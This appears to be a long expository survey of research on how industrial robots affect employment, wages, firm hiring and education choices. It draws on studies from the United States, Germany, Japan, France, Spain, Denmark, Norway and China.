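In *Robots at Work*, Graetz and Michaels (2018) compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. Industries that added more robots became more productive and paid higher average wages. There was no clear fall in total employment, but low-skilled workers' share of it fell. Comparing industries captures job changes at a car plant but not at the shops and cleaning firms around it, so it misses the American losses and German gains outside manufacturing. Dauth and colleagues add that robots can have no effect on total employment and still move many workers from one kind of job to another.

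The findings for Europe as a whole differ somewhat from those for Germany. *Will robot replace workers?* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2024) cites a study of European Union regions in which one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the employment rate by 0.16 to 0.20 percentage points, about half the local American effect. The same study found no significant effect on wages.

Japan has used robots on a large scale for longer than any other country, but the studies of the United States and Germany leave it out because the IFR changed which Japanese machines it counts as robots. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024), in *Robots and Employment*, used the Japanese robot association's own records, which go back to 1978. Their method relies on differences in how fast prices fell for different kinds of robot. When welding robots became cheaper relative to assembly robots, the car industry gained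 more than the electrical industry because it does more welding. Industries and areas where the relevant robots became cheaper bought more robots and also employed more people.

The Japanese evidence measures the effect of existing types of robot becoming cheaper, while the American and German comparisons also capture robots that take over new tasks. The task model in the previous section implies that robots taking over new tasks are more likely to harm workers than cheaper robots are. Part of the contrast between Japan and the United States could therefore come from what each study measured.

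### Why the effects differ between countries

Labour institutions explain some of the difference between Germany and the United States. Within Germany, Dauth and colleagues compared regions with above-average and below-average union membership. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered manufacturing employment by about 0.26% where unions were strong and 0.75% where they were weak, and plants in the strongly unionised regions kept twice as many additional workers. The loss of entry-level factory jobs was also larger where unions were weak, so strong unions do not seem to have protected existing workers at the expense of the young. But both estimates are imprecise, and the regions may differ in ways unrelated to unions.

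Keeping workers on also protects other local businesses. Robots did not lead to mass layoffs in Germany, so factory workers kept spending at local shops. In the United States, falling local spending accounts for much of the job loss. This would explain why the effects on jobs in the two countries differ much more outside the factories than inside them.

Exports may also matter, because the productivity effect is larger for a car maker that can sell its extra output worldwide. In Germany, robots in car making account for the growth in service jobs, while robots in other industries reduced factory employment without a similar gain elsewhere. Germany exports many cars, and Dauth and colleagues suggest that access to a large market increased the benefit. Japan also exports many cars.

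Population ageing is another possible explanation. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that countries such as Germany, Japan and South Korea adopted robots quickly partly because they were short of middle-aged production workers. A robot that fills a job no one applies for does not put anyone out of work. Nobody has cleanly separated these explanations, which would be hard to do with so few countries to compare.

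### Objections to the regional estimates

#### There were too few robots to matter

The typical gap between a fairly exposed American zone and a fairly unexposed one is only about one robot per 1,000 workers, so a few extreme places could drive the result. When Acemoglu and Restrepo removed the ten most exposed zones, most of them in Michigan, the estimated effect of exposure (measured with European data) on employment rose from 0.45 to 0.57 points, but its margin of error more than doubled.

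The small number of robots limits the total damage. Over the same period, imports from China lowered the American employment rate by about 1 percentage point, two and a half times as much as robots did by the local estimate. Acemoglu and Restrepo also considered two forecasts for 2015 to 2025. In one, the world's stock of robots quadruples and the American employment rate falls by a further 1 point. In the other, the stock almost triples and the rate falls by 0.6 points. The stock actually grew from about 1.5 million to about 5 million, between the two forecasts. The forecast job losses would follow only if American factories added robots as fast as the world did and each new robot had the same effect as the earlier ones.

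#### The results are really about car making

Car making accounts for two thirds of the variation in robot exposure between American zones, so a separate decline in the American car industry could look like an effect of robots. To test this, Acemoglu and Restrepo split exposure into robots in car making and robots in all other industries. With their full set of controls, one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the employment rate by 0.46 percentage points in car making and 0.37 in other industries, a difference well within the margin of error. The wage estimates are also similar, but those for other industries are much less precise. When they measure changes within two shorter periods, the wage effect outside car making is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

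The American job losses do not depend on cars alone, although the wage losses depend more on them. In Germany, the factory job losses remain when car making is excluded, but the gains in service jobs do not. A country with many robots but no large car industry may therefore not see the same outcome as Germany.

#### Trade or older decline caused the losses

Robots and Chinese imports mostly affected different industries. Within American manufacturing, robot adoption was lower where Chinese imports grew faster, and controlling for imports barely changes the estimated effect of robots on employment. In the industries that adopted the most robots, output grew while employment shrank, which is hard to explain by falling demand for their products.

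Between 1970 and 1990, employment and wages in the zones that later received many robots followed the same trend as in other zones, so these zones were not already in decline. The estimated effect of robots on employment is about 30% smaller if the analysis does not control for textiles, paper and printing, which used few robots and lost many jobs for other reasons. In Germany, manufacturing had grown faster in the counties that later received more robots, so an older decline cannot explain their later losses.

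#### Comparisons between regions miss what regions share

The hardest objection to answer is that robots may also affect employment in towns that have few of them. In the two-town example, employment fell by 1 point in the clothing town, which had few robots. Robots elsewhere may have caused part of that fall, for instance if former car workers moved to the clothing town and competed for jobs. Or they may have made the fall smaller by lowering the price of cars, leaving people with more to spend. The comparison produces the same estimate in both cases because it uses only the difference between the towns.

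Acemoglu and Restrepo found that population changes were about a quarter as large as employment changes and inconsistent between calculations, so most of the adjustment seems to have happened locally rather than through migration. They rely on their model for the remaining shared effects, and different assumptions could give a larger or smaller national loss.

Graduates often look for work across the whole country, so robots might change the pay for a degree by similar amounts everywhere. Studies that compare regions would not detect that change, even if every student responded to it.

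### What the averages of many studies show

Dozens of studies have examined how robots affect jobs and pay, and several teams have combined the results in meta-analyses. In *Robots vs. Workers*, Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic (2025) collected 644 estimates of the effect on employment from 33 studies and 195 estimates of the effect on wages from 19 of those studies. They conclude that the overall relationship is minimal in both cases.

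The original studies use different units, such as jobs per robot or percentage changes in pay. Guarascio and colleagues therefore convert each estimate into a partial correlation, a number between −1 and 1:

r = t ÷ √(t² + d)

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, and d is the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of observations. In the 2024 version of the study, the average is −0.02 for employment and −0.03 for wages.

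These partial correlations do not measure effects in jobs or money. The American estimate of 0.39 points is about 4.3 times its standard error and comes from 722 zones, which gives a partial correlation of roughly −0.16. The German estimate, 171 more days with the original employer, is about 4.5 times its standard error, but it comes from about 720,000 workers, so the partial correlation is only about 0.005. Both effects are statistically clear and large enough to matter to the people concerned. An average partial correlation near zero means that robots explain little of the variation in jobs and pay, but an additional robot can still matter to the workers nearby.

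Averages can also mislead if researchers publish some results more readily than others. Small studies give imprecise estimates, which should scatter evenly above and below the true effect. If these are mostly negative, similar studies with positive results have probably gone unpublished. Guarascio and colleagues found no clear sign of this for employment. For wages, three of their six main tests point to a bias towards negative results. The corrected average wage effect is between −0.004 and −0.006 with methods that rely on the most precise estimates, but slightly positive with some others.

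Two larger collections of wage estimates also have averages near zero. One is *Robots and Wages*, in which Jurkat, Klump and Schneider found only limited evidence of publication bias. The other, by a team at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, contains 2,586 estimates. The three meta-analyses draw on many of the same studies, so their averages do not independently confirm one another. The disagreement about publication bias matters little in practice, because the average is close to zero with or without the correction.

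The differences between estimates matter more than their average. In the analysis by Guarascio and colleagues, American estimates of the effect on jobs are clearly more negative than those from other developed countries. For wages, American and European Union estimates are both lower than those from the rest of the developed world, by about the same amount. Jobs with little routine work do better than others. Results are also more favourable in studies that simply correlate robots with employment than in studies that use an instrumental variable, as one would expect if thriving businesses buy more robots. The average also combines estimates for regions with estimates for single firms, and a firm that grows after buying robots may be taking work from its competitors.

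Differences between skill levels matter most to someone deciding how long to study. The estimated effect on wages is most negative for medium-skilled workers, and this result holds in all of the study's main checks. The result for low-skilled workers is weaker and disappears in some of the checks. An earlier version of the work by Battisti and colleagues also found that medium-skilled workers were the most vulnerable to robots. In Germany, most medium-skilled workers have completed an apprenticeship, the qualification that became less common among young workers in the counties with more robots.

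## Do firms that buy robots employ fewer people?

Manufacturers that buy robots usually end up employing more people than similar manufacturers that don't. This finding and the American regional estimate of about six jobs lost per robot can both be right, because a firm that cuts its costs can take customers from firms that haven't, and those firms may then cut jobs.

### How an adopter can hire while its industry loses jobs

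Suppose an industry makes 1,000 units a year with one worker per unit. One firm makes 100 of those units and buys robots, which reduce its labour to 0.8 workers per unit. It lowers its price and sells 140 units, so it now needs 112 workers and hires 12. The lower price attracts new customers to the industry, but they buy only 10 units. The firm takes the other 30 sales from its rivals, which cut output from 900 units to 870 and lay off 30 workers. The industry loses 18 jobs overall, and all the layoffs are at firms without new robots.

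A researcher who looked only at the adopter would see employment rise by 12%, even though employment in the industry as a whole fell by 1.8%. Comparing the adopter with its rivals makes the effect look even larger, because it counts the rivals' losses as part of the adopter's gain. Employment at the rivals fell by about 3%, so the gap is about 15 percentage points.

Total employment depends on total sales. The robots save the labour of 28 people (0.2 × 140), so the industry would keep all its jobs only if its sales grew by 28 units instead of 10. If the adopter took its customers from foreign firms, its own country could gain jobs while other countries lost them.

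### Gains at adopters and losses at their rivals

Testing this requires data on which firms own robots, which the IFR's industry totals don't show. In Spain, a survey of about 1,900 manufacturers asks about robots every four years. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka used the survey's records from 1990 to 2016 in *Robots and Firms* (2021). Adopting robots raised a firm's output by almost 25% within about four years and its employment by about 10%. Labour costs as a share of production value fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, and average pay did not clearly change.

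Koch and colleagues estimate that Spanish firms without robots lose about 10% of their jobs when robot users' share of their industry's sales rises from zero to half. This result is less secure than their result for firms that adopted robots, because the estimated job loss was no longer statistically significant when they measured the spread of robots with IFR data instead of the survey.

In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) used customs records, tax files, suppliers' client lists and a government survey to identify French manufacturers that bought robots. Only 598 of 55,390 manufacturers did so between 2010 and 2015, but those firms had about 20% of manufacturing employment. Hours worked grew by 10.9% more at the buyers than at comparable firms. The difference is 5.4% when firms are weighted by size.

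To measure the effect on rivals, they compared firms in the same main industry that sold different mixes of products. Of two plastics firms, for example, one might face more competitors with robots because it also sells car parts. A firm's employment fell by 2.5% when the share of its competitors with robots, measured by sales, was 10 percentage points higher. For French manufacturing as a whole, these estimates imply that adopters' gains raise employment by 0.7% and their rivals' losses lower it by 3.9%, a net loss of 3.2%.

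The size of that loss is uncertain. Comparing firms within broader industry groups gives a net loss of only about 1.2%. Neither figure includes jobs that cheaper French goods may have created in other industries. In the United States, *Robots and Work*, a study of manufacturing plants from 2010 to 2022, found that employment at plants that adopted robots rose by 15% relative to similar plants that did not. Non-adopters lost jobs there too, but the gains and losses roughly cancelled within industries. Job growth at adopters is therefore a poor guide to the overall effect on employment.

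### Growing firms buy robots

The robots also may not be the reason the adopters grew. A manufacturer that wins a large export order may hire 50 people and buy robots in the same month, and in a simple comparison, the 50 jobs would look like an effect of the robots.

Adopters differ from other firms before they buy robots. *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics* (Humlum 2021) found that the typical adopter in Denmark already had about seven times the sales of a typical non-adopter in its industry. In Spain, exporters were 3 to 5 percentage points more likely than non-exporters of similar size to later adopt robots. Among Spanish firms of similar size, those with a larger share of university graduates were less likely to adopt, perhaps because robots could do less of the work at those firms.

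Koch and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each firm with its own past and reweighting the sample so that adopters and non-adopters had similar sales, growth and productivity beforehand. They also tested whether firms that would have robots four years later were already producing more than expected. Before any correction, these firms produced about 7% more. After the reweighting, the estimate was still about 7% but less precise, so it was no longer statistically significant. Some of the measured growth may therefore have started before the robots arrived.

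Event studies make this easier to see by lining firms up by the year they adopted robots and following employment before and after. Dixon (2020), in *The Employment Consequences of Robots*, did this for Canada by linking customs records of robot imports to payroll data. The paper later appeared in a journal as Dixon, Hong and Wu's *The Robot Revolution* (2021). On an index set to 1 in a firm's first year in the data, employment at adopters stayed between 1.06 and 1.08 for five years before the purchase. It rose to 1.17 in the year of the purchase and then stayed between 1.21 and 1.23.

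The flat line before the purchase suggests these firms were not already expanding. It does not rule out the export order as the cause, because that would also make employment jump in the year the robots arrived. Dixon also matched adopters with similar firms and, separately, predicted robot purchases from falling robot prices and the kind of manual work each industry did in 1995. Both methods gave a positive effect of similar size.

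Evidence from the Netherlands is less favourable. *Firm-Level Automation* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) covers all kinds of automation, including outside manufacturing. Firms that automated grew faster than other firms, but their employment growth slowed markedly around the time they automated. Automation can therefore seem to help employment when researchers compare these firms with other firms, but to harm it when they compare them with their own earlier growth.

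Subsidies offer another way to separate the effect of machines from the effect of good prospects. In *Winners and Losers of Technology Grants*, Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri (2025) studied small and medium-sized Finnish firms that applied for European Union grants between 1994 and 2018. The grants paid for new machinery, including robots and computer-controlled machine tools. All the applicants wanted to invest, so firms that narrowly missed a grant are a better comparison than firms that never applied. The winners went on to employ more people, and the mix of skills in their workforce did not change.

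Stenhammar (2024), in *Essays in Structural and Technological Change*, adds that firms used the grants mainly to expand production rather than to automate existing work. The Finnish result therefore shows that new machinery can create jobs at a small firm that wants to grow, but it may not apply to a large car plant that buys robots to replace welders. The comparison also cannot rule out that the grant winners took business from other firms, as the French adopters did.

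### Which work shrinks inside the firm

A firm can replace workers with robots and still hire, so its total employment is a poor measure of how much robots replace labour. Labour used per unit of output is a better measure, and it fell at firms that adopted robots in all three countries below.

| Country | Change in output | Change in labour | Labour per unit of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | almost +25% | jobs, about +10% | about −12% |
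| France | value added, +20% | hours, +11% | about −8% |
| Denmark | +20% | total wage bill, +8% | about −10% |

The Danish average covers occupations that fared very differently. Firms that adopted robots cut their spending on production workers, such as welders and assemblers, by 20% while output rose by 20%, so they spent a third less on those workers per unit of output. They hired more "tech workers", a group that includes skilled technicians, engineers and researchers.

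Humlum then put these firms in a model of the whole Danish economy, in which adopters take sales from other firms and workers can change occupation. In the model, robots raised average real wages by 0.8%. Tech workers gained 3.3%, while production workers in manufacturing lost 5.4%. If nobody had been able to change occupation in response to robots, the production workers' loss would have been eight times as large. Older production workers bore most of the harm because younger ones had time to move into technical work or other growing occupations.

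In Canada, managers fared worst. Using matched firms, Dixon estimates that doubling a firm's stock of robots is associated with about 1% more employees in total but about 5% fewer managers. Statistics Canada's *The Effect of Robots on Firm Performance and Employment* (2020) reports that the number of managers fell by 47% between 2001 and 2006 at firms that adopted robots, compared with 5% at other firms. These raw figures also reflect other differences between the two groups, so they overstate how much can safely be attributed to robots.

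Dixon's explanation is that managers spend much of their time checking other people's work. Robots make fewer errors and make output easier to measure, so each remaining manager can supervise more people. This suggests that robots can threaten managers' jobs as well as manual ones.

Dixon also found that employment fell in middle-skilled jobs, which in this study require a trade qualification or a two-year college degree. It rose in jobs that require no more than high school and in jobs that require a university degree. A school leaver who takes a short vocational course could therefore end up in the group of jobs that shrank. But Koch and colleagues found no job losses for low-skilled workers in Spain and no clear difference between occupations, and the Finnish grants did not change the skill mix.

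### What happens to the people already employed

Even if a firm employs more people after automating, they may not be the same people. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) followed individual Dutch workers in all private industries except finance. Firms tend to automate in bursts, so the study tracked workers' earnings before and after a burst of spending on automation.

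After a firm automated, its existing workers were more likely to leave. Over five years they lost wages equal to 9% of one year's earnings, or about 3,600 for someone earning 40,000 a year, mostly because they spent fewer days in work. The loss was larger at small firms, and for older workers and those with a middle level of education. Investment in computers caused no such losses.

A loss of 3,600 over five years is small next to the 50,000 cost of a year's study in the earlier example, but it is an average over everyone at the firm, including people whose jobs were never at risk. The losses are probably much larger for those who left. In *Robots and Workers*, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2023) found that when Dutch firms adopted robots, earnings and employment fell among blue-collar workers in routine or replaceable tasks, while other workers gained. Those blue-collar workers also bore the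 losses when a competitor adopted robots.

The Dutch results contrast with those from Germany, where manufacturing workers exposed to robots tended to stay longer at their original plant. The German study measures industrial robots and the 2025 Dutch study measures automation in general, so differences in how Dutch and German employers treat their staff may not fully explain the contrast.

### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

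Robots are more likely to complement workers when employers cannot fill their vacancies and the machines do only the most tiring part of the job. Japanese nursing homes fit this description. Their robots include devices that help staff lift residents and devices that monitor residents. Most would count as service robots under the ISO definition.

The selection problem also arises with nursing homes, because a home that is doing well may buy robots and hire staff at the same time. In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026) addressed this by using differences in the subsidies that Japanese regions offer for care robots. A home cannot choose its region's subsidy, so similar homes in different regions adopt robots at different rates. Adoption made it easier to keep staff and increased the number of care workers and nurses. The results would be biased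 if regions with generous subsidies also helped nursing homes recruit in other ways.

In an earlier version of their paper, Eggleston and colleagues found that the extra staff were on flexible contracts and that regular nurses' monthly pay fell. They suggest that pay fell because the robots had made the work less burdensome.

A separate study, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston's *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, helps explain why homes with robots still need people. As robots took over some tasks, care workers spent more effort on "human touch" tasks. Homes with robots used physical restraints less and had fewer residents with pressure ulcers. But robots that help residents move were associated with more falls, which is a reason to keep staff nearby.

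### Which comparison answers which question

"Do robots replace workers?" can mean several things, and each needs different evidence.

| Question | Comparison that can answer it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Do robots do work that people did? | Labour per unit and mix of jobs at adopters, before and after | Jobs at other firms |
| Does the industry lose jobs? | Adopters and their rivals together | Jobs in other industries |
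| Does the local area lose jobs? | Areas with more and fewer robots | Effects that all areas share |
| Do existing workers lose out? | The same people over time | People the firm never hired |
| Does pay for a type of work fall nationally? | A model of the whole economy | Anything its assumptions exclude |

On the first question, the evidence for substitution is fairly strong, because firms that adopted robots in Spain, France and Denmark all needed less labour per unit of output. On the second, the French and American results disagree. Growth at robot-buying firms does not prove that robots don't replace people, because whether those firms grow is a separate question.

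A student deciding whether to stay in education needs to know what work will pay across all employers, with and without the extra schooling. Studies of individual firms cannot show this, because workers who lose jobs at rival firms compete for jobs elsewhere, which can affect pay there too. Humlum's model comes closest, but it groups people by occupation rather than schooling, and its wage figures depend on an assumption about how easily workers can move from production into technical work.

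## Do people study and train more where robots arrive?

In American areas that received more robots, more people went to college, mostly to community colleges close to home. *Automation and Human Capital Adjustment* (Di Giacomo and Lerch, 2023) estimates that four more people enrol for every additional robot.

Whether that is too much education depends partly on why they enrol. If school leavers study because the local factory has stopped hiring, they give up little pay and the economy loses little output while they study. Those who enrol because the pay premium for a degree has risen may be learning something valuable, or may only be competing harder for a job that someone else would have filled.

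### Four more students for each robot

Lerch's doctoral thesis, *The Effects of Industrial Robots on U.S. Local Labor Markets* (2023), gives a full account of the study in a chapter written with Di Giacomo. Lerch and Di Giacomo apply Acemoglu and Restrepo's method to education, comparing commuting zones by how the share of people aged 19 to 64 studying for a degree changed between 1993 and 2007.

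One more robot per 1,000 workers raised that share by 0.30 to 0.35 percentage points, or about 3% of its 1990 level of 11.8%. The sample covered about 147 million people in the United States, which added about one robot per 1,000 workers over the period, or 120,000 in total. That is 3.7 additional students per robot according to the colleges' own records and 4.3 according to household surveys, so the result does not depend on self-reports.

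About 90% of the extra undergraduates went to two-year colleges. Community colleges are cheap, and many of their courses are technical. Public ones charged about 2,500 dollars a year in 2007–08, compared with 7,000 at public four-year universities. Enrolment at four-year universities and in graduate programmes did not clearly change.

Students often move to another area to study, which could distort a comparison between areas. Lerch therefore separates students who had moved from those who already lived nearby, and finds that the whole increase came from locals. Exposed areas attracted slightly fewer students from elsewhere, and their own young people were no more likely to leave for college.

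Only about 23% of community college students graduated within three years, and robots did not clearly change that rate. The share of people with a two-year associate degree later rose in exposed areas, by about 0.17 percentage points for each additional robot per 1,000 workers, so some of the extra students finished. But if they graduated at the usual rate, many paid for some college and left without a degree.

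Graduations also shifted towards computer science and engineering, business and economics, and social sciences. Natural sciences such as physics did not gain.

The thesis estimates about one enrolment for every four workers displaced. This ratio is doubtful because, combined with four students per robot, it implies that each robot displaced about 16 workers, while Acemoglu and Restrepo's local estimate is about six. Their figure would give two enrolments for every three lost jobs. Most of the students are not the workers who lost jobs. People aged 19 to 34 account for 70% of the increase, and many of them had probably never had a full-time job.

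Lerch finds that competition from Chinese imports raised enrolment by about as much as robots did, after adjusting for how much each varied between areas. People may therefore be responding to the loss of factory work, whatever its cause, rather than to robots.

A second American study also links robots to higher college enrolment, but its estimate is much larger. Gunadi and Ryu (2023), in *How Do People Respond When They Know That Robots Will Take Their Jobs?*, find that a 10% rise in robot exposure is associated with a college enrolment rate about 2.5% higher. The country had about one robot per 1,000 workers in 2005, so a 10% rise was roughly 0.1 robots per 1,000. The other study's estimate implies that this many robots would raise enrolment by only about 0.3%. The two studies cover different years and may define the enrolment rate differently, but an eightfold gap is a good reason not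 to treat "four students per robot" as a constant. Gunadi and Ryu also find that people with more exposure to robots during their school years were more likely to earn a college degree later.

### Did study become cheaper, or better paid?

Robots could raise enrolment by lowering the pay students give up while studying, or by raising the extra pay a qualification brings afterwards. Pay and enrolment would follow different patterns in each case. The table gives the thesis's estimates of the effect of one more robot per 1,000 workers.

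| Education | Change in yearly pay | Change in premium over no degree | Change in enrolment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No college degree | −2.8% | – | – |
| Associate degree (two years) | −3.0% | no clear change | +0.28 points |
| Bachelor's degree (four years) | −1.6% | +2.5 points | no clear change |

The premium rose for bachelor's degrees but not at two-year colleges, where the extra students went. Di Giacomo and Lerch conclude that enrolment rose mainly because its opportunity cost fell.

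Di Giacomo and Lerch gave a different account in a blog post about an earlier version of the study. They put the effect at about five students per robot, or one for every three displaced workers, and argued that young people were responding to a growing pay gap between college-educated and other workers. The thesis examines the two kinds of degree separately and finds that the pay gap grew only for the kind that attracted few extra local students.

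The new explanation is more convincing, but lower pay cannot be all of it. In the earlier example, a year of study costs 50,000 and raises pay from 40,000 to 43,000 for 40 years. If robots permanently cut both salaries by 3%, the year costs 1,200 less, but the yearly gain also shrinks, from 3,000 to 2,910. The net value of studying falls slightly, from about 9,400 to about 8,800. A permanent and equal percentage cut in pay should therefore not lead more people to go to college.

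The data rule out a rising wage premium as the reason people chose community college. The most likely reason is that jobs were hard to find. Employment fell most for people without a college education, and someone who cannot find work gives up no pay by studying. The degree may also make later unemployment less likely. In 1990, about 10% of workers without a degree had jobs that robots could replace, compared with 3.7% of those with an associate degree and 1% of those with a bachelor's. Lerch mentions this protection as a benefit of the associate degree. It is a return on education, as higher pay is, but a comparison of salaries may not capture it. The data therefore don't show that students were studying only to pass the time.

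The premium may matter more to students who consider jobs outside their local area. When Lerch measures exposure to robots across a student's whole state instead of the local area, enrolment at four-year universities also rises with exposure. Different students may be responding to the local and wider job markets.

Studying because there are no jobs can still be wasteful, since teaching costs money and taxpayers cover much of it at public colleges. But it differs from a race, in which each student's effort forces others to study more just to keep their place. The American enrolment figures can be explained without such a race.

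### When routine jobs disappear

Industrial robots mainly replaced factory workers. Other machines, such as computers and answering machines, took over office work, much of it done by women without a college education. In 1970, more than 70% of working women aged 18 to 30 who had not been to college were in occupations that were easy to make routine and automate.

Chuan and Zhang (2021), in *Non-College Occupations, Workplace Routinization, and the Gender Gap in College Enrollment*, ask whether the loss of these jobs helps explain why American women overtook men in college enrollment. They compare commuting zones between 1960 and 2000. To isolate the effect of technology, they predict the loss of routine work from each zone's industries in 1950 and from national changes in the administrative content of newspaper job advertisements.

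When the share of routine jobs fell by 1 percentage point, the share of young women with a high-school diploma who went to college rose by about 0.6 points. The effect on men was smaller and not consistently distinguishable from zero. Men without degrees could still become electricians, machinists or truck drivers, and many of those jobs paid above the national median. Women without degrees had fewer good alternatives. The share of non-college occupations in which at least 70% of workers were women fell from 34% in 1970 to 13% in 2000.

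Using a model of how people choose education and jobs, Chuan and Zhang attribute about two thirds of the growth in women's enrolment between 1980 and 2000 to the decline of routine work, though that share depends on the model's assumptions. The college premium for women rose partly because the jobs open to them without college got worse, so a rising premium alone is not a sign of a race.

Data from Norway show in more detail whose education choices change. Bennett, Liu and Salvanes (2023), in *The Decline of Routine Tasks, Education Investments, and Intergenerational Mobility*, follow people born between 1987 and 1997 from the age of 16, when Norwegian pupils choose between academic and vocational high school. They compare areas where national trends implied a large loss of routine jobs with areas where the implied loss was small. Their measure covers all routine work, and areas more affected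 by automation lost more of it.

The average decline in routine work between 2003 and 2013 lowered the share of young people who qualified in a trade by 0.8 percentage points, or 8%. It raised the share enrolled in college at 21 by 1.2 points, or about 3%, and enrolment in science, technology, engineering, mathematics and medicine by about 12%. Fewer pupils dropped out of high school. In Germany, apprenticeship qualifications also became less common among young workers in areas with more robots. But Bennett and colleagues record where each person lived at 16, so newcomers to an area cannot explain their result.

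The response differed sharply between pupils:

| Group | Change in college enrolment | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter of school grades | +1.1 points, about a fifth | trades −1.5 points |
| Highest quarter of school grades | no clear change | moved from other subjects into science and technology |
| Father without a college degree | +1.5 points, 5% | trades −0.7 points |
| Father with a college degree | no clear change | moved from other subjects into science and technology |

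In the cohorts old enough to check, most of the increase in college enrolment lasted until graduation, which eases the concern that pupils with weak grades would start college and fail. The link between a father's college education and his child's also became weaker where routine work declined most, narrowing an old gap between the children of college-educated fathers and other children.

In Norway, the loss of routine jobs changed both the college premium and the opportunity cost of studying. College workers earned about 6% more than trade workers in 2003, and the job losses widened that gap by 1 point, or 15%, partly by lowering trade workers' pay. College's lead over trades among young people grew by 9%, which gives an elasticity of about 0.6 (9% divided by 15%). The elasticity was about 2 for pupils with the lowest grades and about zero for those with the highest.

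These figures don't fit well with a general race for credentials. If everyone were studying more to stay ahead of each other, the strongest pupils would have reason to respond too. Their enrolment had limited room to rise because most already went to college, but their switch into science and technology looks like an adjustment to demand. The figures don't show that every extra place was worth its cost, since college is free to Norwegian students and the state pays for the teaching.

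### Jobs, pay and training in China

Robots arrived much faster in China than in the United States or Europe, with most of the growth after 2010. Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2024), in *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?*, follow 7,098 Chinese workers outside farming from 2010 to 2016. The survey returns to the same people every two years, so they can compare each worker's situation with that worker's own situation when the city had fewer robots. Like Acemoglu and Restrepo, they use European robot adoption as an instrument.

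Their journal article grew out of a longer working paper, Giuntella, Lu and Wang's *How do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?* (2022), which also covers workers' families. The next table compares the two papers. Each figure is the effect of a rise in exposure of one standard deviation, which measures the typical spread between cities and years. The figures therefore cannot be compared directly with the American effects, which are per robot.

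| Outcome | 2022 working paper | Journal article |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of having a job | −6.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Hourly pay | −9% | −8% |
| Hours, for those still working | +14% | +8% |
| Yearly pay, for those still working | no clear change | no clear change |
| Took technical training in the past year | +1.4 points | +1.1 points |
| Retired early | +0.2 points | +0.2 points |
| Household has debts other than a mortgage | +1.9 points | not covered |
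| Child attends after-school classes | +4.3 points | not covered |

The article's estimates are all in the same direction but mostly a little smaller, and the effect on hours is much smaller. People who kept their jobs worked longer to make up for lower hourly pay. The losses were largest among workers with no more than a middle-school education, whose chance of having a job fell by 7.2 percentage points. Workers with at least three years of college had no clear losses.

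The pay results are less certain than the job results. They stop in 2014 because a technical fault left out income data for people who had not changed jobs from the 2016 survey. When Giuntella and colleagues compare only the first and last years for each outcome, the estimated fall in hourly pay is smaller, at about 3%, and the estimated fall in employment is larger, at about 10 percentage points.

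Technical training includes computer skills, accounting, foreign languages and driving. Only about 4% of workers took any in a given year, so a rise of 1.1 percentage points is an increase of about 27%. Among workers aged 16 to 24, the share rose by 4.2 points from a base of 3.4%, more than doubling. Giuntella and colleagues found no effect on political and ideological training, which teaches no job skills. This makes it less likely that exposed cities were running more courses of every kind. But employers paid for some of the technical training, so the increase reflects both workers' own choices and decisions by the firms that bought the robots.

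### Extra tutoring for children

Chinese parents also seem to have prepared their children for a harder job market. The 2022 working paper reports that families spent 10% more time on children's education and invested 24% more in after-school activities.

About 18% of children attended after-school classes, and exposure to robots raised this share by 4.3 percentage points, a 24% increase. Most of the increase was in academic tutoring in subjects such as mathematics, Chinese and English. Parents' total spending on education did not clearly change.

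The result on time is weaker. Family members spent 0.3 to 0.4 more hours a week helping with homework, on top of an average of about 4.5. When Giuntella and colleagues compare each child only with the same child in other years, the increase is similar in size but no longer statistically significant. Children also saw their parents on more days a week, apparently because parents replaced grandparents as the main carers. Some parents may have been at home more because they had lost their jobs rather than because they had decided to invest in the child.

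Households in exposed cities borrowed more, but the borrowing does not seem to have paid for schooling. It let families keep up their other spending while pay and jobs were falling.

The extra tutoring could amount to an arms race, since it is academic tutoring in exam subjects. Suppose 30 pupils compete for ten places at a good school. If one pupil takes extra lessons and moves from eleventh to tenth, that pupil gains a place and another loses one. If all 30 take the same lessons, the order may not change, and the only benefit from the time spent is what the children learned.

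But the parents also had a good reason to choose tutoring regardless of what other families did. Robots were hurting workers with little schooling but barely affecting those with three years of college. If tutoring helps a child reach college and do more productive work, both the family and the economy gain. To distinguish this motive from a race between families, researchers would need to know whether the tutored children learned more, or whether families started tutoring because their neighbours had. The working paper measures neither, so its findings fit a race and a sensible adjustment equally well, though the flat spending on education suggests that any race was modest.

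### Do adults retrain?

Older workers mostly did not respond by studying. In China, exposure to robots had no effect on training among workers aged 45 to 59, but made them more likely to retire early. The investment rule would predict no increase in training, since a 55-year-old has few working years left to recover the cost of a course.

In the United States, college enrolment rose among people over 35, though by less than among the young. About 85% of these older students had no job while they studied, which suggests that many enrolled after losing one. But few of the men whom robots pushed out of the labour force went to college. In another chapter of the thesis, Lerch estimates that study accounts for only about 8% of the increase in men aged 25 to 64 who were neither working nor looking for work, while early retirement accounts for about 40%.

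The men who went back to study often already had a degree. Among white men aged 25 to 34, a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure raised the share who had left the labour force and were studying by 0.20 percentage points for graduates, but only 0.03 points for non-graduates. For adults, then, the more common problem may be too little retraining among the people whose jobs are most at risk.

This evidence doesn't establish whether people in automatable jobs train more or less than people in safe ones. The Chinese study follows the same people over time, so it measures only how their own training changes. A welder may take more courses after robots arrive and still take fewer than an accountant. That gap may reflect the employer's choice, since an employer who plans to replace the welder has little reason to pay for the welder's training.

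### Expected risk and actual exposure

Economists calculate an area's exposure to robots from robot counts and the industries there, but people decide whether to study based on the exposure they expect, which may be quite different. Workers who don't know that robots are coming have no reason to prepare, and alarming headlines may lead others to retrain even if robots never reach their jobs.

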